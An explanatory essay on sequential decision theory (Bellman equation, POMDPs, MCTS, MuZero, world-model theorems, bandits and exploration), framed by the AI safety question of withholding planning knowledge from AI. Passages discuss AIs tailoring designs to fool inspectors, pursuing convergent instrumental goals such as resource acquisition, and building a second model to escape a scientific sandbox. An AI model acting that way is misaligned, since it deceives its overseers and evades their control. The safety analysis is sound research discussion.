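# Planning, optimal control and reinforcement learning theory as general know-how for pursuing goals

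## The mathematics of deciding step by step, and why some would leave it out of an AI

The theory of sequential decision-making is the mathematics of choosing a series of actions when each action affects the situation in which the next is chosen. Its main branches are dynamic programming, which the American mathematician Richard Bellman founded around 1950; optimal control, which treats the same problem in continuous time; and reinforcement learning, in which a program uses a numerical reward to improve its choices by trial and error. Factories use the theory to schedule repairs, and robots use it to navigate. The goal is represented only as a set of numbers, and the same procedures work whatever those numbers stand for.

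This indifference to the goal matters for AI safety. A few researchers have suggested building AI systems that are strong in science and engineering but ignorant of some other subject, usually human beings, to limit the harm they can do. A general method for reaching goals seems like another candidate for exclusion. Whether leaving it out would make sense, or is even possible, depends on what the method consists of, and a very small example shows most of it.

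### States, actions and rewards

Take a factory machine that is either Good or Worn. In each period the owner either runs it or repairs it. Running a Good machine earns 10 and, half the time, leaves it Worn. Running a Worn machine earns 4 and leaves it Worn. A repair takes up the whole period, costs 3 and makes the machine Good.

Good and Worn are the states, meaning the possible situations at a given moment. Running and repairing are the actions, and the sums of money are the rewards. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, such as "run when Good, repair when Worn". States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write T(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and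 R(s, a) for the expected immediate reward. In an MDP the agent always sees which state it is in.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward can depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. If a machine that had been repaired twice wore out faster than a new one, "Good" would no longer be an adequate description, and the state would have to include the number of past repairs.

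Because the machine may run forever, its rewards could add up to infinity. The usual remedy is to multiply rewards by a discount factor, γ, for each period of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward one period away counts for 0.9 of its value and a reward two periods away for 0.81. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to a process that stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, as if the factory had a 10% chance of closing in every period.

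### From the principle of optimality to the Bellman equation

Finding the best policy by listing every possible course of action and comparing the totals soon becomes impractical, because choosing between two actions in each of twenty periods gives more than a million sequences. A fixed sequence is also a poor plan when the right choice depends on whether the machine has worn out.

*The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) starts from the observation that a decision-maker doesn't need the whole sequence of decisions, only what to do in the present state. This led to the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the decisions that follow it in an optimal policy must be optimal for the state it produced. If a better continuation existed, substituting it would raise the total return, so the original policy would not have been optimal.

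The equation follows in a few steps. Let Vₙ(s) be the best expected total with n periods left, starting from state s. With one period left there is no future to consider, so V₁(s) is simply the largest immediate reward on offer. With n periods left, the owner picks an action a, collects R(s, a), and lands in some state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′). By the principle of optimality, the best that can follow from s′ is Vₙ₋₁(s′), which counts for γ times its value because it comes a period later. Hence:

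Vₙ(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) Vₙ₋₁(s′) }

where the sum runs over all the states s′ that could come next. As n grows, an extra period at the far end matters less and less, and the numbers settle down to a limit V(s). The limit satisfies the same equation with V on both sides:

V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) }

This is the Bellman equation, where the value function V gives the best total reward the agent can expect from each state onward. The equation has exactly one solution. An agent that knows V can act optimally by choosing the action that attains the maximum in each state. It doesn't need to look far ahead, because V already accounts for future rewards.

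Seventy years later, the idea is still central to the field. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), almost all reinforcement learning algorithms involve estimating value functions, which satisfy Bellman's equations.

### The machine, worked through

For the machine there are two equations, one for each state. In both, the running option comes first and the repair option second.

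V(Good) = max { 10 + 0.9 × (½ V(Good) + ½ V(Worn)), −3 + 0.9 × V(Good) }

V(Worn) = max { 4 + 0.9 × V(Worn), −3 + 0.9 × V(Good) }

Suppose first that the owner never repairs the machine. A Worn machine then earns 4 at every step forever, which is worth 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40. A Good machine is worth about 50.9.

If the owner repairs whenever the machine is Worn, then V(Worn) = −3 + 0.9 V(Good). Substituting this into the running option for a Good machine gives 0.145 V(Good) = 8.65, so V(Good) is about 59.7 and V(Worn) about 50.7. Running the Worn machine for one more period and then repairing it yields 4 + 0.9 × 50.7, or 49.6, which is less than 50.7. Repairing a Good machine yields 50.7, which is less than 59.7. Both maxima therefore hold, and because the solution is unique, repairing when Worn is the best policy. The owner gives up 7 in the period of the repair, paying 3 instead of earning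 4, but more than recovers it later.

One can guess the policy and check it when there are only two states, but thousands of states require a procedure. Value iteration, which follows from the derivation above, starts with values of zero and applies the equation repeatedly, one sweep for each additional period. The first five sweeps for the machine are as follows.

| Periods left | Value if Good | Value if Worn | Best action if Worn |
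|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 4.0 | Run |
| 2 | 16.3 | 7.6 | Run |
| 3 | 20.8 | 11.7 | Repair |
| 4 | 24.6 | 15.7 | Repair |
| 5 | 28.1 | 19.1 | Repair |

With only one or two periods left, there is too little time for a repair to be worthwhile. With three or more, repairing is the better choice, and this never changes again. The values take much longer to settle, needing about sixty sweeps to come within 0.1 of 59.7 and 50.7. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the policy is often right long before the values are.

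### When the agent cannot see the state

Now suppose the owner cannot see the wear, and the accounts arrive too late to reveal it, but the owner can make a test part after each run. A Worn machine spoils the test part 40% of the time, and a Good one 10%.

This is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP: an MDP in which the agent gets only imperfect signals of the state. Acting on the most likely state will not do in general. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building that is almost certain it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. Such a robot might do best to go and read a sign, which would never occur to it if it simply picked one of the two floors and carried on. The agent has to keep track of its own uncertainty, and it does so with a belief state, a probability for each state it might be in. After an action a and an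 observation o, the new belief follows from Bayes' rule:

new b(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s), divided by whatever makes the beliefs add up to 1

Here O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to s′, and the sum runs over the states s in which the agent might have started. In the machine example, the owner starts with a machine that is certainly Good and runs it once, so the probability of Worn before the test is 0.5. If the test part is spoiled, the weights are 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for Worn and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Good, and the probability of Worn rises to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.8. If the part is sound, it falls to 0.4.

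The belief state holds everything in the past that is relevant to the future. A POMDP is therefore an MDP with beliefs in place of states, and the Bellman equation applies to it unchanged. The theory needs no separate category for actions that gather information. Making a test part, asking the way and walking into a wall each change both the world and the belief a little, and the equation values both effects by expected reward. But the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the exact belief state and the policy based on it "wildly intractable" to compute.

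### The same numbers with other names

Nothing in these calculations used any fact about machines. Change the labels and the owner becomes a farmer or an oncologist.

| Machine | Field | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Fertile | Fit |
| Worn | Exhausted | Frail |
| Run it | Sow it | Give the full dose |
| Repair it | Leave it fallow | Pause the treatment |

Suppose sowing a fertile field earns 10 and exhausts it half the time, and the other numbers also carry over. Then the farmer should leave an exhausted field fallow, and a fertile one is worth 59.7. The patient example is close to actual research. *From mechanistic models to artificial intelligence*, a paper on simulated older patients being treated for cancer, uses an MDP whose states combine frailty (Fit or Frail), the latest test result and the current dose (full or reduced). The reward is quality-adjusted life years, which count a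 year in poor health as less than a full year. The model draws on 15,298 observed transitions between visits in a synthetic cohort and is solved by value iteration, as in the machine example.

Bellman's 1954 article already opens with a list of uses that includes replacing factory machinery and scheduling patients at a clinic. For the partially observable case, the survey chapter *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012) lists robot navigation, medical treatment, spoken dialogue systems and managing invasive species.

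Although the same method applies to any subject, relabelling the problem isn't quite enough, because the answers depend entirely on the facts of the subject. If the cost of a repair rises from 3 to 6, the best policy changes, and the owner should now run the Worn machine for ever. To use the method on a field, someone has to find out how fast the soil recovers, and the Bellman equation doesn't help with that.

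### Why the generality worries people

The method works for any aim that someone can write down as a reward, just as it works for any subject matter. If we replace the owner's rewards with a reward of 1 for every period the machine spends Worn, solving the same Bellman equation in the same way gives a saboteur's policy, which is to run the machine until it wears out and never repair it. Most technical knowledge, by contrast, is tied to some range of uses.

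The literature on restricting what an AI knows began with knowledge of people, however, not with planning. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged safety researchers to put more work into AI systems that function well without any model of human preferences or behaviour. Their leading argument concerns independent audits. A very capable system might design a city's transit network, for example, and people would inspect the design before building it. If the system knows nothing about people, a design that looks good to the inspectors is decent evidence of a good design. If the system has learned what people approve of, it may have fitted the design to the inspectors, and their approval is much weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. They concede that leaving out human models does not remove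 the problem, since developers who keep debugging a system until its output looks right are also selecting for output that looks right, but they consider that pressure weaker.

Their other main argument is that a bug can cause worse failures in a system that has information about what people value than in one that has information only about puzzles. Their toy example is an objective with its sign reversed. OpenAI had this accident in 2019 while training its GPT-2 language model on human ratings. A code change flipped the sign of the reward while the researchers were asleep, and by the time they woke up the model was writing fluent text of the kind raters had been told to mark lowest. Without information from the ratings, the model could not have produced that kind of text so consistently.

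Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a design called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools (methods for inspecting a model's internal workings) to check that its reasoning covers nothing else. Without a detailed picture of people, the model would be much less able to deceive them. Hubinger acknowledges that STEM AI could not help align later AI systems with human wishes, because its safety depends on never reasoning about humans. He adds that it might even make matters worse by speeding up technology without making the next systems safer.

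Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that systems of this kind give up too much usefulness. Shah argued that each bit of information about what people want halves the enormous number of ways an AI system could behave. On this view, the most useful systems take in the most bits and interpret them correctly, which means they already model humans well. Without that information, a system's performance is limited. Shah added that avoiding human models helps only if developers can forgo the most useful systems, which would take either very strong international coordination or a single developer far ahead of everyone else.

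The strength of this objection depends on the task. It seems right for the transit network, which exists to carry people where they want to go, and Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge the difficulty themselves. It is weaker for protein folding, where physical facts determine whether an answer is correct. Hubinger expects AI for such problems to bring economic gains, possibly larger than those from any other form of advanced AI. In a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Shah agreed that it was worth steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, but doubted that developers could get good general scientific reasoning from an AI that hadn't learned it from humans.

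What neither proposal takes away is the ability to plan. Hubinger thinks it likely that the best possible STEM AI would still have convergent instrumental goals, meaning intermediate aims such as acquiring resources that serve almost any final aim, and that these would set it at odds with people. A model that considers only its scientific sandbox might also build a second model that looks outside it. Shah made a related point in 2021: a scientific system far beyond human ability, if it had goals, would have reason to want more resources, hence to study the outside world, and the outside world contains people. Ignorance of humans is then a gap that a good enough planner can fill. From here it is a short step to the thought that the planning should go as well, or at least the theory that teaches it. (Knowing the theory and running a program that acts on it are different things, and the difference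 turns out to matter a good deal.)

### The mathematician who must not know about 333

Yudkowsky (2015), a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named this kind of restriction in *Epistemic exclusion*. An epistemic exclusion keeps an AI from modeling some particular part of physical or mathematical reality, or lets it model that part only in a deliberately crude way. If the AI can revise itself, the exclusion must also keep it from wanting to model that part. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had yet worked out how to build such an exclusion, and he expected difficulty because most facts connect to many others.

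In one of the illustrations, developers want an AI that predicts everything in the world very well except what is in their basement. But the basement affects the rest of the house, so an AI under pressure to predict the house will tend to develop something that functions as a model of the basement.

The other illustration, which is closer to the present subject, is an excellent mathematician who must never know whether 333 is prime. The mathematician has to avoid casting out nines, the old check that adds up a number's digits, because the digits of 333 add up to 9, which means 9 divides 333. Multiplying 3 by (100 + 10 + 1) is also off limits, because the product is 333. Not knowing this one fact requires avoiding parts of ordinary arithmetic, and there is no obvious place to stop.

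The Bellman equation looks harder to keep out of an AI than the fact of whether 333 is prime. Deriving it required only expected values and an argument about swapping one continuation for a better one. Its continuous-time form, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, is closely related to an equation in classical mechanics. Garrabrant argued in the 2021 conversation that overseers could distinguish thinking about physics from thinking about humans more easily than they could distinguish innocent thinking about humans from manipulative thinking. That advantage is smaller if the forbidden subject is mathematics that physicists also use.

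Yudkowsky's examples are thought experiments about perfect exclusion, so they don't show how much an AI would lose under a partial one. According to the same short article, most practical reasons for an exclusion require only a good enough degree of ignorance, not perfect prediction of everything else. Developers who filter a model's training data want this practical kind of ignorance.

The case for leaving this theory out of an AI depends on the theory being both powerful by itself and easy to separate from other knowledge. Knowing it may amount to a general capability for pursuing goals in any environment, or it may only provide a framework that can't be used until someone fills in the states, probabilities and rewards. If it is closer to the second, leaving it out adds little safety. Physics and engineering also use the same mathematics, so it is unclear whether developers could build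 an AI for science and engineering without it. If the mathematics is used throughout physics, excluding it would remove a lot of science too.

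## What a planning method needs to know about its environment

The factory owner could work out when to repair the machine because the problem supplied every number needed. Value iteration computes values and a policy from transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor, all of which have to be supplied. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) divides the field by what the agent knows about its environment. The problem belongs to control and dynamic programming if the agent knows the dynamics and sees the state. An agent that doesn't know the dynamics has to learn them, or learn a policy directly by trial and error.

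A world model is an estimate of how the environment responds to each action. If planners could do well without one, knowing the theory would be powerful by itself.

### Searching a tree of possible futures

Value iteration visits every state on every sweep, which becomes impractical when there are many states. A factory with fifty such machines has 2⁵⁰ combinations of Good and Worn, about a quadrillion. Tree search starts from the present state and considers only states reachable from it. The nodes of the tree are states and the branches are actions.

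Monte Carlo tree search grows this tree unevenly, spending most of its effort on the branches that have done well so far. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) describes it as a loop of four steps:

1. Selection: start at the present state and follow the branches already in the tree, taking the highest-scoring action each time, until some successor state is still missing from the tree.
2. Expansion: add one missing successor.
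3. Simulation: from the new state, play random actions until the game ends or a depth limit stops it.
4. Backpropagation: carry the result back along the path, updating the average result and the number of visits at each node.

The score in the first step is

average result + 2C √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times the search has tried this action there, and C is a constant. The second term is a bonus for neglected actions. Suppose that after ten simulations move A has won 5 games out of 8, and move B 1 out of 2. With C at ½, A scores 0.63 + 0.76 = 1.39 and B scores 0.50 + 1.52 = 2.02, so the next simulation goes to B although A has the better record. This rule is known as UCT, and *Ensemble UCT Needs High Exploitation* (2015) credits it to a 2006 paper by Kocsis and Szepesvári. When time runs out, the program plays one of the moves from the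 root. According to *Monte Carlo Tree Search Based Tactical Maneuvering* (2020), common choices are the move with the most visits and the move with the highest win rate.

Instead of a table of probabilities, the loop needs a simulator that returns a next state for any state and action, and a score at the end. In chess, the rules provide both. If the simulator is wrong, the search will find moves that are good in the simulator but may not be good in the real game.

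### AlphaZero, MuZero and DreamerV3

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, had a perfect simulator. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go and no other knowledge of the game. A neural network replaced the random playouts. For any position, it estimated the final result and gave each move a probability, and the search used both to choose which moves to explore. The program played against itself, and after each game, training moved the network's estimates towards the actual result and its move probabilities towards those produced by the search. Each round of search therefore improved the network that guided the next.

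AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. The fully trained version lost none of 100 games against Stockfish, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and his co-authors used the same settings for all three games, except for one noise level scaled to the number of legal moves, but trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

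*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which replaces the rules of the game with three learned functions. The first turns the board or screen into an internal state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes an internal state and a candidate action and predicts the reward and the next internal state. The third takes an internal state and gives move probabilities and a value. Tree search then runs over internal states, much as AlphaZero's runs over positions. The internal states need not resemble the real board, because training only adjusts the functions to predict rewards, values and moves accurately.

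MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and beat the previous best method on 42 of 57 Atari video games. In Go, searching with the learned model worked as well as searching with the true rules, even with about a hundred times more search time per move than in training. In Atari, extra search helped much less, perhaps because the model was less accurate. To learn without the rules, MuZero needed 20 billion frames of experience per Atari game, or more than ten years of continuous play at the console's usual speed.

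The later system DreamerV3 went furthest in using one method for many kinds of task. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) applied it to over 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes, with a single configuration, adjusting only the amount of training per step of play for each benchmark. DreamerV3 has a world model, a "critic" that estimates values and an "actor" that chooses actions. The actor and critic train on imagined sequences of 16 steps that the world model generates. The critic's target has the form of the Bellman equation, reward now plus discounted value later, with the actor's own choices in place of the maximum. During play, the actor chooses actions without any search.

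The hardest test was collecting a diamond in the video game *Minecraft*, which requires finding or making twelve items in order, in a world that is different each time. Earlier systems had needed recordings of human play or a specially staged series of lessons. DreamerV3 found diamonds in all ten training runs without either, within about 100 days of game time. (Hafner and colleagues did make blocks break faster and let the agent craft an item with a single action.)

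| System | Supplied | Same for every task | Learned afresh for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Rules of the game | Search, training method, nearly all settings | Move probabilities, values |
| MuZero | Observations and rewards | Search, training method | World model, move probabilities, values |
| DreamerV3 | Observations and rewards | Training method, nearly all settings | World model, values, policy |

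In each case the method carried over very well but the knowledge did not, and Hafner and colleagues leave a single world model for many domains to future work. They also tested what DreamerV3's performance depends on by stopping some of the training signals from shaping the world model's internal representations. Performance fell more without the signal for reconstructing observations than without the signals for predicting reward and value, so most of the performance came from learning about the environment in general, without reference to the task.

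### Reading a world model out of a policy

Three successful designs don't prove that a world model is necessary. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour could arise without internal representations of it. Many later systems learn a policy directly and have no component labelled a model.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good at enough different goals has a world model anyway, encoded in its policy. Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. The transition probabilities must not change over time, and the agent must be able to reach every state from every other. The factory machine meets all these conditions.

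The agent receives a goal as an input and follows a policy without randomness. The simplest goals are to reach some state now, next or eventually. Longer goals chain these together, and the number of links is the depth, n. Goals can also offer alternatives: one of the paper's examples is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. The agent has failure rate d if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − d) times the best achievable. Then anyone who can query the policy can work out an estimate of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

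√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

If P, the chance that running a Good machine wears it out, is 0.5 and an agent has d = 0.2, the error is at most √(0.5 / 40), or about 0.11, at depth 51 and at most 0.035 at depth 501. Competence over long sequences matters more here than reliability. An agent that manages only a tenth of the best success rate, but does so up to depth 501, still reveals P to within 0.1. But if P is 0.01, the bound at depth 51 and d = 0.2 is 0.022, more than twice P, so the agent may be ignorant of such rare events.

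The proof uses a bet to recover the wear rate from the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent can achieve its goal either by running the machine first and then seeing it wear out at most k times in ten further runs from Good, or by repairing it first and then seeing it wear out more than k times in ten such runs. The agent cannot influence how often a run causes wear, so it should choose the likelier option, and its first action shows which one it chose. If the wear rate is one half, the chance of the machine wearing out at most four times in ten is 0.38, and the chance of at most five is 0.62. A perfect agent therefore repairs first for every k up to 4 and runs first from 5 upwards. The switch at 5 out of 10 reveals the rate. If the machine wore out in only one run in five, the switch would come at 2. An imperfect agent may switch somewhat early or late, which is why the bound depends on d.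 Each trial adds two links to the goal and the opening action adds one, so a goal with ten trials has depth 21.

Richens and colleagues tested the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank with goal depth at about the predicted rate.

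The theorem shows that the policy contains the information in a model, but not that the agent consults that model or plans with it. A huge list of correct responses to every goal would satisfy the theorem just as well as a program running tree search.

### Short-sighted agents and agents with one goal

The result requires goals that extend beyond the next state. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at every goal concerning only the next state while its policy reveals nothing about any particular transition probability. For example, if the goal is for the machine to be Good next period, the agent should repair it whether running a Good machine wears it out 10% of the time or 90%.

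How much an agent needs to know also depends on how many aims it must serve. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measured how much an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the transition probabilities learns from seeing the best policy for a single reward function. This is the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. With two states and two actions, as in the machine example, it comes to two bits, just enough to pick out one of the four possible policies. Specifying the transition probabilities exactly would take infinitely many bits. So an agent with one fixed aim can get by on very little knowledge of its world, but it needs a full model if it must serve many aims.

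### Randomness, hidden states and uneven skill

Two papers in 2026 tested how far the theorem depends on its assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended it to agents that choose at random. For these agents, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two halves of a bet gets at least half the best success rate while its choices reveal nothing about the environment. The estimate is also less precise. For P = 0.5 and d = 0.2, the error bound rises from about 0.11 to 0.21 at depth 51, and from about 0.035 to 0.05 at depth 501.

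Cifuentes then proved the same bound for environments in which the agent sees only imperfect signals of the state. The bound holds even when every state looks identical, because the goals still refer to the true states and have no deadline. After its opening action, the agent can wander at random and will eventually complete the trials, perhaps without ever finding out that it has succeeded. The agent needs knowledge only for the opening bet. As Cifuentes points out, the result would fail for goals stated in terms of what the agent observes, and a penalty for slowness might break it too. The extension to randomness therefore seems the more useful of the two. The paper also shows that much simpler bets are enough, such as one between a run of identical outcomes and a run of the opposite ones.

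Another difficulty is that real agents are good at some things and bad at others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that no fixed failure rate below 1 can hold at every depth for an imperfect, non-random agent that responds only to the current state and the goal. They therefore examine one transition at a time, using goals whose success depends only on that transition. An agent booking something on a website needs an accurate model of the login step but may be quite wrong about pages it never visits. For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.01, their bound at depth 51 is about 0.012, compared with 0.10 from the original theorem. The advantage fades for agents that fail often, because part of the new bound doesn't shrink with depth. Their procedure also takes the true probability as an input, so it can only check an agent against an environment the tester already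 understands.

### Where the model can come from

If broad competence requires a world model, then the theory of planning is not enough for competence. Someone could know every theorem in dynamic programming and still not know where to switch in the bet about the machine, because the answer depends only on the wear rate. The dependence also runs the other way, though more weakly. Richens and colleagues observe that an accurate world model is enough, in principle, to find a good policy for any well-defined objective, but that policy still has to be found. Search can find it, and training can also build the results of search into a policy, as with MuZero, which played Atari well even when it chose its moves without looking ahead.

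World models often aren't hard to get, so we can't assume the theory is harmless just because it needs one. MuZero and DreamerV3 learned theirs from play. Zhu suggests that language models pick up implicit ones from text, which is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences. In much of engineering, the model is already in the textbooks. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, separates physical settings, where equations or a simulator can often check a predicted transition, from scientific ones, where researchers only partly know the mechanisms and have to run experiments.

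An AI built for science and engineering would therefore have many of its world models by design. If it had the equations of a chemical reactor and a quantity to minimise, it might lack only a planning method. Industrial controllers already work this way, using a model of the plant to replan at every step. For such goals, withholding the theory would at least deny the system something it didn't already have.

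But if something like the theorem holds outside small finite worlds, a system with no detailed model of human beings, like Hubinger's STEM AI, could not be reliably good at long and varied tasks involving people, however much planning theory it knew. This limit would last only until the system built such a model, and a system that can act in the world can do that by choosing actions that give it the information it lacks.

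## How agents explore what they do not know

An agent in an unfamiliar environment has no model to plan with, so it must choose some actions to learn from the results. The theory of exploration, which covers these choices, is arguably the most general part of the subject because it applies when nobody knows the facts yet.

### Slot machines and clinical trials

The simplest exploration problem, the multi-armed bandit, has one state and several actions. A gambler faces a slot machine with several arms, each paying out at its own unknown average rate, and wants to win as much as possible over many pulls. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, suggested clinical trials as a more worthwhile setting, where the arms are treatments and each pull assigns one to a patient.

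Suppose treatment A cures 60% of patients and treatment B cures 50%, but the doctors don't know this. Each patient who gets B costs a tenth of a cure on average. These losses add up to the regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible policy. Lai and Robbins proved that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of patients, for any rule that keeps regret low whatever the true cure rates are. In the long run, the number of patients who get B is at least about

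ln n / D

where n is the total number of patients and D (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how quickly results from B rule out a cure rate as high as A's. Here D is 0.0204, so roughly 450 of the first 10,000 patients get the worse treatment, and roughly 680 of the first million.

The logarithm arises because B may be better than A and have done poorly so far only by chance. Each further trial of B makes this less likely by a constant factor, but the loss from wrongly abandoning B grows with the number of patients still to come. The number of trials needed to keep the expected loss small therefore grows with ln n.

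Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, achieved logarithmic regret with a very simple rule, UCB1. After trying each arm once, always choose the arm with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln n / s)

where n is the number of pulls so far and s is the number of times this arm was the choice. This is the UCT score from tree search with C at ½. It is an upper confidence bound, a plausible upper limit on the arm's true average, and if it is too high, further pulls bring it down.

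UCB1 requires only that rewards lie between 0 and 1. After n trials, its regret is at most 8 ln n / Δ for each inferior arm, plus a small constant, where Δ is the gap between that arm's average reward and the best arm's. For the two treatments, this guarantee is weak at first. After 10,000 patients, the bound is about 740 lost cures, compared with 1,000 if everyone received B. After a million patients, it is about 1,100, compared with 100,000.

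A cruder method, ε-greedy, usually takes the arm with the best average so far and picks at random the rest of the time. If the share of random picks is fixed, regret grows in proportion to n. Auer and his co-authors made the growth logarithmic again by shrinking that share over time, but their proof requires knowing a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the next. In their experiments, ε-greedy almost always performed best when it was well tuned, but its performance worsened rapidly when it was badly tuned. A variant of UCB1 usually did about as well as the well-tuned rule without needing such prior knowledge of the problem.

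Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores at random, but more selectively. It keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true average, draws one value from each distribution, and picks the arm with the highest draw. If treatment A has cured 60 patients out of 100 and treatment B has cured 5 out of 10, and all cure rates seemed equally likely at the start, the next patient has about a one in four chance of getting B.

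Gittins showed in the 1970s that when rewards are discounted and the arms are independent, the best policy is to give each arm an index and always play the arm with the highest one. An arm's index is the highest fee per pull at which it would still be worth playing, with the freedom to stop at any time, so it doesn't depend on the other arms. Suppose an arm pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. With a discount factor of 0.9 its index is 0.91, so the gambler should try it even if another arm pays a certain 0.9. The gambler can switch after one round if the arm pays nothing, and keep playing it if it pays 1. With a discount factor of 0.5 the index falls to 0.67, because the gambler values those later rewards less.

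Even with these rules, an agent still needs luck or time. Kulkarni and Lugosi (1997) proved that, under mild conditions, for any rule and any fixed number of pulls, there is some pair of arms on which the rule does almost as badly as random guessing. This can happen when the arms are too similar to tell apart in that many pulls, in which case choosing the worse one loses little reward.

### Twenty states in a row

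Exploration gets harder when an agent must travel to the states it needs to learn about. For example, suppose 20 states are arranged in a line. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The correct action can differ from state to state, and the agent receives a reward only after 20 correct choices in a row.

An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 2²⁰ attempts, or once in a million. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a chain of this kind, called a combination lock, to show that ε-greedy exploration can be disastrous here, though it is only inefficient in bandits. Until the first success, every action has an average reward of zero, so ε-greedy has no best action to favour. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) compares the chain to *Montezuma's Revenge*,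 an Atari game notorious for its rare rewards.

An agent that remembers which action failed in which state needs at most 21 attempts, and 11 on average. Each failure reveals the correct action in one state, so after 20 failures the agent knows the whole sequence. The method would be the same if the states were rooms in a maze or steps in a chemical process.

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) uses the term "deep exploration" for taking an action because it puts the agent where it can learn more later. In the paper's example, a chest at the far corner of a grid may hold treasure, and each step towards it slightly reduces the agent's reward. An agent that considers only the rewards it has seen will learn to stay away from the chest.

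A standard way to get deep exploration is optimism in the face of uncertainty, which extends the idea behind UCB1 to MDPs. The R-max algorithm (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) counts a state as known once the agent has tried every action there a set number of times. It assigns the maximum reward to all other states and solves the Bellman equation for the resulting model. The agent then follows a plan that leads either to real reward or to an unknown state, where it gathers the missing data.

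UCBVI, from *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), replaces the sharp line between known and unknown with a bonus for uncertain actions. The bonus depends on how much the outcomes have varied, and it shrinks as the agent gathers data. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods of this type need on the order of

S A H³ / ε²

attempts to find a policy within ε of the best total reward, ignoring logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an attempt. No method can do better in the worst case. The formula has no exponential term, which is what separates these methods from random choice on the lock.

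### Exploring before there is a goal

R-max and UCBVI explore in order to maximise one particular reward. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, asked how an agent should explore if it will learn its goal only afterwards. In the first phase, the agent acts in an unknown MDP and sees states but no rewards. In the second, it can no longer act, and someone gives it a reward function, perhaps one chosen to be as awkward as possible. It must then compute a nearly optimal policy from the data it already has. Their algorithm works as follows:

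1. For each state and time step, create an artificial reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. Run an existing learning algorithm on this reward to find policies that reach the state.
2. Change these policies so that they act at random on arrival, and pool them. Repeatedly draw a policy from the pool, run it and record what happens.
3. Estimate each transition probability from the recorded frequencies.
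4. Once the real reward function arrives, solve the estimated MDP, for example by value iteration.

Some states are almost impossible to reach, so the agent can't collect much data about them. Jin and colleagues ignore any state that no policy reaches with probability above a small threshold. Such states contribute very little to the total reward of any policy, whatever the goal.

The algorithm needs on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² attempts when rewards are at most 1 per step. Jin's team also proved that every method needs at least about H²S²A/ε² attempts in the worst case. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) closed the gap for environments whose transition probabilities can change from step to step. It raised the lower bound to H³S²A/ε², which matches the number of attempts an algorithm from 2021 needs.

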